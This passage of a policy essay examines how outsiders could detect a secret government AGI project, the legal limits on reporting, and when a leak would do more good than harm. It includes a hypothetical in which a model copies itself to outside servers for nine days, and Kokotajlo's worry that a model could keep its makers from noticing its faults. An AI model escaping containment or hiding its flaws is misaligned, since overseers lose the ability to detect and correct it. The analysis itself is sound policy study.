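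A late model release is similarly ambiguous. Federal officials have reportedly held back several models already, so a delay need not point to a secret project. The essay suggests that a company might also blame a delay on the model's habit of cheating on tasks. Outsiders could try to calculate whether a company had far more computing power than its customers needed, but they would have to know how much customers used its models and how much computing power each use took. Companies rarely disclose this in enough detail.

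Several weak signs together can be stronger evidence, though less than it may seem. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a secret project exists, or odds of 1 to 19. She then sees three signs, each twice as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 19, a chance of about 30 percent. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors might delay a release, publish less and buy more chips, all for the same reason. In that case the three signs are worth little more than one, and the chance is nearer 10 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

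### A visible building with an unknown use

Outsiders can have a good estimate of a data center's size and still not know what it is for. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site with 221 MW of computing equipment but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. The purpose of American sites can be just as unclear, because contracts between AI companies and data center owners are often secret.

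A secret project could therefore run inside a site that everyone knows about. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. A tenth of that would be about seven times Parshall's 20,000-chip cluster. An analyst could not detect that tenth from the site's total power use, because large data centers typically run at anywhere from 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The room to hide a project is also growing, because the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

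More frequent power readings could help show whether a data center is training AI models. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Using simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter on a data center's supply could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but ordinary smart meters record every 15 minutes or every hour, so existing utility records would not show the rhythm. Even a fast enough meter would not reveal what the model was for. A project whose AI agents did research would also do a lot of its computing by running finished models, as commercial sites do for customers.

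Security needs may make it harder to hide a secret AGI project in an existing commercial building. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that a secure national project would need a newly built data center. Satellite images would show it, but it might look like one more commercial site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main ways to verify an agreement. Three use equipment in or attached to the chips, and the others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. To find out that a project had hidden a failed safety test, someone would still need to question its staff or inspect its systems.

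### What reporters may photograph and print

Reporting on signs that outsiders can see carries less legal risk than printing a leak. A satellite image has no confidential source for prosecutors to identify, and no official has broken a promise to supply it. In 1945 a federal appeals court reversed Edmund Heine's espionage conviction for sending Germany information about the American aircraft industry, because he had collected it from sources the government had not kept secret. A judge did block Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which drew heavily on public material, but the judge relied on a statute about nuclear weapons. Reporters face the same risks as with a leak if they ask an official to confirm a finding and the official reveals something classified.

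Some limits apply to images. The president can designate military installations that nobody may photograph without permission, and a related law covers publishing the pictures. The government also licenses American satellite companies and can restrict what they photograph on national security grounds. It can also buy exclusive rights to images, as the Pentagon did in 2001 with one company's pictures of Afghanistan. Companies set their own terms too. According to its *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, the Federation of American Scientists temporarily removed some pictures of the Chinese silos because a satellite company did not allow its images to be laid over a competitor's.

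Access to records is less consistent. Some local governments put building and air quality permits online, but utilities generally keep customers' bills private. An agency could answer a request for federal records with a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the records exist. Federal sites can also get exemptions from disclosure rules. In 1995, after workers sued over toxic waste at the Air Force's secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton exempted the base from environmental rules that would have required it to disclose classified information.

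## Would a leak from a classified AGI project do more good than harm?

An insider could tell a reporter things about a secret AGI project that satellite images and chip records can't show. Whether she should depends mostly on what she would disclose. She could leak a memo showing that managers lied about a dangerous model, or a copy of the model itself, but the best arguments for leaking the memo don't support releasing the model.

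### Five kinds of disclosure

The table covers a project run by the U.S. government. Its entries are judgments based on the assumption that the leaked information is accurate.

| What the source discloses | Public benefit | Help to rivals | Can anyone limit the damage afterward? | A narrower disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | High; voters can't debate a project they don't know about | Low to moderate; a rival might spend more on its own | Partly; officials can explain the project but not hide it again | Tell more members of Congress |
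| A safety failure | High, especially if managers hid it | Low if the account leaves out methods | Mostly; managers can pause and fix the fault | What happened and who knew, without the technical cause |
| Unlawful conduct or a plan to seize power | Very high | Low | Mostly | The order or legal memo alone |
| Capability levels | Moderate | Moderate to high | Only if someone can fix the systems at risk | A general description, after those fixes |
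| Technical methods or model weights | Low | Very high | No; copies spread | A description of the danger |

The case for disclosure is strongest when the leak is evidence of a crime or a planned seizure of power. A rival could do little with a leaked order to make the system obey one faction in the government, but judges, legislators and the officers who would have to carry out the plan could act on it. News of a safety failure might even make a rival more careful.

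Leaks about a project's capabilities are harder to judge. Voters can't decide whether the project is worth its risks without some idea of what it has built. But if a leak reveals that a model can break a common kind of encryption, attackers also learn where to look, and if it reveals that an approach works, rival researchers learn where to spend their money.

A source may also find it hard to describe a failure without giving away a method. Researchers told Harris and Harris, of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, that a single insight could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. According to RAND, a company can keep its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads. A source who meant to describe an accident could therefore reveal what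 made the model powerful, and her editor might not notice. The editor could reduce this risk by asking officials before publication which details are dangerous, but that would give them a chance to delay the story.

### The argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, later founded the AI Futures Project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the group published in April 2025, he estimated that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to automate their research. A few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

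That group would also decide questions that are hardly technical, such as whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed, or whether security staff could use it to find leakers. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the president to be much of a check. A project's leaders would have good reason to involve him early, because a president who had already approved the secrecy would hear a whistleblower and think "Traitor!"

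Secrecy would almost certainly leave these decisions to a few people, but whether they would decide badly is less certain. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably build a system far more capable than humans, with goals they had not intended, and believe it was safe. He worries most about a fault that leads the system to keep its makers from noticing it. He points out that SpaceX still loses rockets even though it understands their physics well, and nobody has comparable laws for how training shapes an AI's goals.

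No one can test that forecast yet, but secret programs have had serious blind spots before. John Yoo, for example, made a legal mistake on wiretapping when almost no colleague could check his work. People who find a project's risks unacceptable also tend to leave it, as Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, so the remaining staff may agree with one another more than outside experts would.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway and that China would learn what was happening whether or not Americans did. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Harris and Harris want much tighter security than Kokotajlo does, but they support his point about China. They advise the United States to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret of the American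 AI companies, though they call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" new ones.

Their assessment comes largely from unnamed insiders and security professionals, and it describes companies with weak security. A classified project would have stronger security, and if that security worked, the argument that rivals already know the project's secrets would fail. Some rivals also know less than others. Germany would have learned far more than Stalin from a newspaper story about the Manhattan Project. Even a government with good spies may doubt their reports until an official document confirms them.

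Kokotajlo's last argument is that outsiders would improve the project's decisions. He wants companies to publish a safety case, a detailed argument that their systems are not a danger, and to let employees criticize it publicly. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to get monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into looking for faults. He admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks project leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm.

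More people examining the project would very likely find more faults, but a leak would not give them the access Kokotajlo proposes. A scientist who reads a leaked memo about a failed test can say whether the failure sounds serious, but she can't question the model or repeat the test. His argument therefore supports a policy of openness better than it supports a leak. A leak would help mainly by forcing the project to give outsiders access.

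In July 2026 Kokotajlo said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Taken literally, that includes training methods, and disclosing those would greatly help a rival in a race. The proposal makes more sense as part of the agreement he was recommending, in which the major powers would verify one another's slowdown. IAPS's *The Hidden AI Frontier* also recommends more oversight of unreleased models, but with companies continuing to protect them from competitors, hackers and foreign governments.

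### The argument for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, argued for strict secrecy that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that obtaining American methods could help China as much as multiplying its computing power by 10 to 100. It argues that stolen weights could be worse, because a model able to do AI research would let China automate its own research immediately.

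Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China would also give the United States time to make AI safe. If the lead were one or two years, the country could spend an extra six months checking that a system was under control, but it would have to rush if the lead were only one or two months. He quotes a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a model's weights from a private company even after a crash effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent. Researchers on such a project would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for handling secrets, and could go to prison for leaking.

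Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi measured graphite and found that it might work in a reactor. Pressed by Leo Szilard, he reluctantly kept the result to himself. Early the next year Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Germany, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check it against. The German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed the project, which is probably too strong, since Germany also gave it far fewer people and much less money than the United States gave its own. Still, withholding one number may have delayed a dangerous rival considerably. But Georgy Flerov inferred from the same silence in the journals that the Americans were working on a bomb, so the secrecy protected a technical result better than it hid the program.

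The argument about lead time depends on a project's leaders using their lead to make the system safe. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent. If managers hid a failed test and went ahead on schedule, they would not be using the lead as he hopes, so a leak about the failure would do little to reduce the safety he wants to protect.

Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI also disagree about how much a leak could speed up a race. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had probably not grasped the importance of AGI and were not yet making their most extreme efforts to steal it. If he was right, news of a secret American project could convince them of its importance. Harris and Harris wrote a year later that China had announced infrastructure spending worth roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for prices, and that the race had already begun.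 If they are right, news that the project exists would add less, though a leaked method would still help China.

The danger also depends on how much advanced AI the government takes over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments can keep military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. So far, events fit that view better than Aschenbrenner's. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts he checked had come true or were on course, but the leading companies had not merged into a national project. Some of the forecasts' deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. While the best models remain on sale, a rival can learn much about American capabilities by using them, so a leak about capability levels reveals less.

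A leak could provoke an attack on the project. Aschenbrenner expects that AGI data centers will need protection from sabotage or even military attack. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might steal what it needed from a leading American company and then sabotage the company's work. In that scenario China acts on what its spies find, so a newspaper story adds little. A leak would be more dangerous if it convinced a rival with poor intelligence that the United States was weeks from an overwhelming advantage. Harris and Harris also want a national project to take part in operations that disrupt rival projects. Publishing those plans could lead a rival to strike first, but Congress should know about them before anyone carries them out.

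Leaks can also make secrecy worse. The Manning and Snowden disclosures both led agencies to control their own staff more tightly. After a leak, an AGI project would probably admit fewer outside experts. Kokotajlo already expects the White House to avoid outside experts because each one could leak. Almost any leak, even a justified one, would lead to tighter secrecy.

But people who favor secrecy have relied on leaks too. Harris and Harris published statements from AI company insiders who said that their employers' security was poor and that executives had silenced complaints about it. Those insiders disclosed company weaknesses to get secrets better protected.

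### Sagar and Delmas on unelected leakers

Even a leak with good results raises the question of who gave the source the right to decide. The political theorist Rahul Sagar asks this in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*. He writes that the people who disclose and publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", in a passage that Manosevitz quotes in a review for a CIA journal. They also know only some of the facts and act on their own sense of right and wrong.

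Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, adds that a leak meant to give the public a choice can take that choice away. Even if voters would have supported secret spying on a foreign leader, they can't have it once a newspaper has described it. The same applies to a secret lead in AI. If an engineer publishes a method because she thinks the public should choose, the public can no longer choose to keep it secret.

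Sagar nevertheless thinks leaks are necessary, and calls them "bitter medicine". Congress and the courts depend on the executive for information, and citizens can't tell whether a secret panel of overseers is doing its job. Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks* lists Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak. The leak should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and disclose as little as possible. The source should also come forward, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

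The conditions leave a lot to judgment. Aftergood thought Snowden seemed to have met most of them. A year later, Sagar concluded in an essay that Snowden had not, partly because all three branches of government had approved the programs. Sagar defines an abuse as a violation of law, but a month before the essay appeared, an appeals court ruled that no law authorized the phone records program. A source may therefore have to decide whether a program is illegal years before any court does.

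In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) answers the objection about unelected leakers without naming Sagar. She agrees that such leaks are normally wrong in a democracy, and calls them "political vigilantism" because the source crosses the boundary around state secrets to challenge how the government uses its power. But she compares justified leaks to civil disobedience, which can strengthen a democracy by showing people what they need to judge. Citizens may question a law even though elected officials passed it, and she sees no reason to treat secrecy differently.

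Her conditions overlap with Sagar's. She thinks the source should try lawful channels first, unless they would be useless, and limit the harm by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully. She also accepts anonymous leaks because sources risk so much. She differs from Sagar mainly in not requiring that the secret be illegal. It may also concern "programs and policies that ought to be known and deliberated about".

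This difference matters more than any other for an AGI project, because the project's most dangerous decisions might break no law. A leak revealing a lawful but secret project to build superintelligence would fail Sagar's test but could pass Delmas's. Delmas seems closer to right about disclosing the project's existence, since voters have a strong claim to know that their government is taking such a risk. But people disagree about what the public ought to know, and she is too confident that misguided leaks would do almost no harm if sources were careful. Even a careful source in an AGI project could disclose a valuable detail without recognizing its value.

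### A concealed loss of control

Suppose a government project is testing a new model, which copies itself to servers outside the test network and runs there for nine days before staff find it and shut it down. Managers tell the project's board that a network fault interrupted the test, and plan to start training a larger model in ten weeks. A safety engineer has the incident log and a message ordering colleagues to write the false account.

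Her evidence is strong, and both Sagar and Delmas would want her to disclose as little of it as possible. The public and Congress would need to know that the model got out, how long it was out, that managers lied and when the next training run was due to begin, but not how the model got out or how the project had trained it. Rivals would learn that the Americans had a model capable of escaping, which would help them somewhat, but much less than those technical details would.

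She meets Sagar's first condition if a law required the project to report such incidents, because the managers would have broken it. Without such a law, the danger would be the same but his definition of abuse might not cover the incident, which is a good reason to write one before any project starts. Delmas's test would cover the incident either way.

The engineer may also be missing something. Perhaps the managers told the president the truth and misled only the board, so that fewer people would know. An inspector general could find this out and she could not, which is a good reason for her to go there first. Under the usual deadlines, the intelligence committees would hear from her after about three weeks, with seven left before the training run. If officials then blocked the complaint, a narrow disclosure to the press would probably do more good than harm, though it would still be a crime.

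### An engineer who would publish the weights

Another engineer on the project has seen no wrongdoing. He thinks no government should control AGI alone and wants to put the weights on the internet. Theodore Hall later said he had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets for a similar reason, because he feared an American monopoly.

His plan fails nearly every condition that Sagar and Delmas set. It reveals no abuse, could help terrorists and hostile governments, and discloses everything. He might sign his name to it, but that would satisfy only Sagar's condition that the leaker come forward. Nobody could take the weights back if he were wrong.

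An employee would have the strongest case for leaking the model's weights if his managers were planning to use the model to take over the government, because giving others the same model might seem like the only way to resist. But he could disclose the plan instead. The weights would also do little for ordinary citizens, because running a large model at full scale takes a data center. Foreign governments and big companies would be best able to use them. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree about most of what a project should keep secret, but both would keep the weights from terrorists.

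### Whether a leak would come in time

In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results. The *New York Times* held its wiretapping story for more than a year, and the legal reforms that followed earlier disclosures took at least 18 months.

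Some reactions were much faster, with the end of COINTELPRO and the Senate's vote to investigate the intelligence agencies each coming within two months of a disclosure. A leak could therefore still help even if the project moved quickly, provided its managers feared exposure or someone with authority ordered a pause. Kokotajlo doubts that any part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. If the president supported it, Congress would have to threaten its funding, and the project might not need much more money once its computers were running.

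An early leak of the project's existence is more useful than a late one because there would be fewer dangerous results to expose and Congress would have time to set rules. Rivals would also have more time to react, which is the main argument for waiting. If the leak is about a safety failure, there is little reason to wait once the source has good evidence and the next dangerous step has a date. Requiring the source to try official channels first is reasonable only if those channels can finish before that date.

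### What better channels could replace

Most of the reasons to leak a safety failure or a crime would disappear if the project had a working channel for reporting them. The channel would need inspectors who could test the models themselves, a short deadline, and a way to reach Congress that no official accused in the complaint could block. The channels Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would meet some of these needs but would not reach Congress.

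Sagar doubts that secret overseers can solve the problem, because the public can't check them either. Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up too easily. Between 1996 and 2012, an executive-branch panel that reviewed agencies' decisions to keep documents classified fully overturned 27 percent of them and partly overturned another 41 percent. These cases show that insiders sometimes rule against secrecy, but they are weak evidence that officials would stop a program the president wanted, because they concerned documents, and people already knew enough to ask for them.

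An official channel for complaints also can't help if the officials who receive them already know about the program and approve of it. Some members of Congress knew about the Bush administration's wiretapping for years and did not stop it. An inspector general also can't settle the complaint of an employee who thinks the public should decide whether to build AGI at all.

Only an official announcement could deal with that complaint. The government could say that the project existed, describe roughly what it had achieved and report serious accidents, while keeping the methods and weights secret. It could also fix vulnerable systems before describing what the models could do to them, which a source acting alone can't do. Aschenbrenner would not go that far, but he notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and writes, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggests that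 the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would be hard to do without revealing the project.
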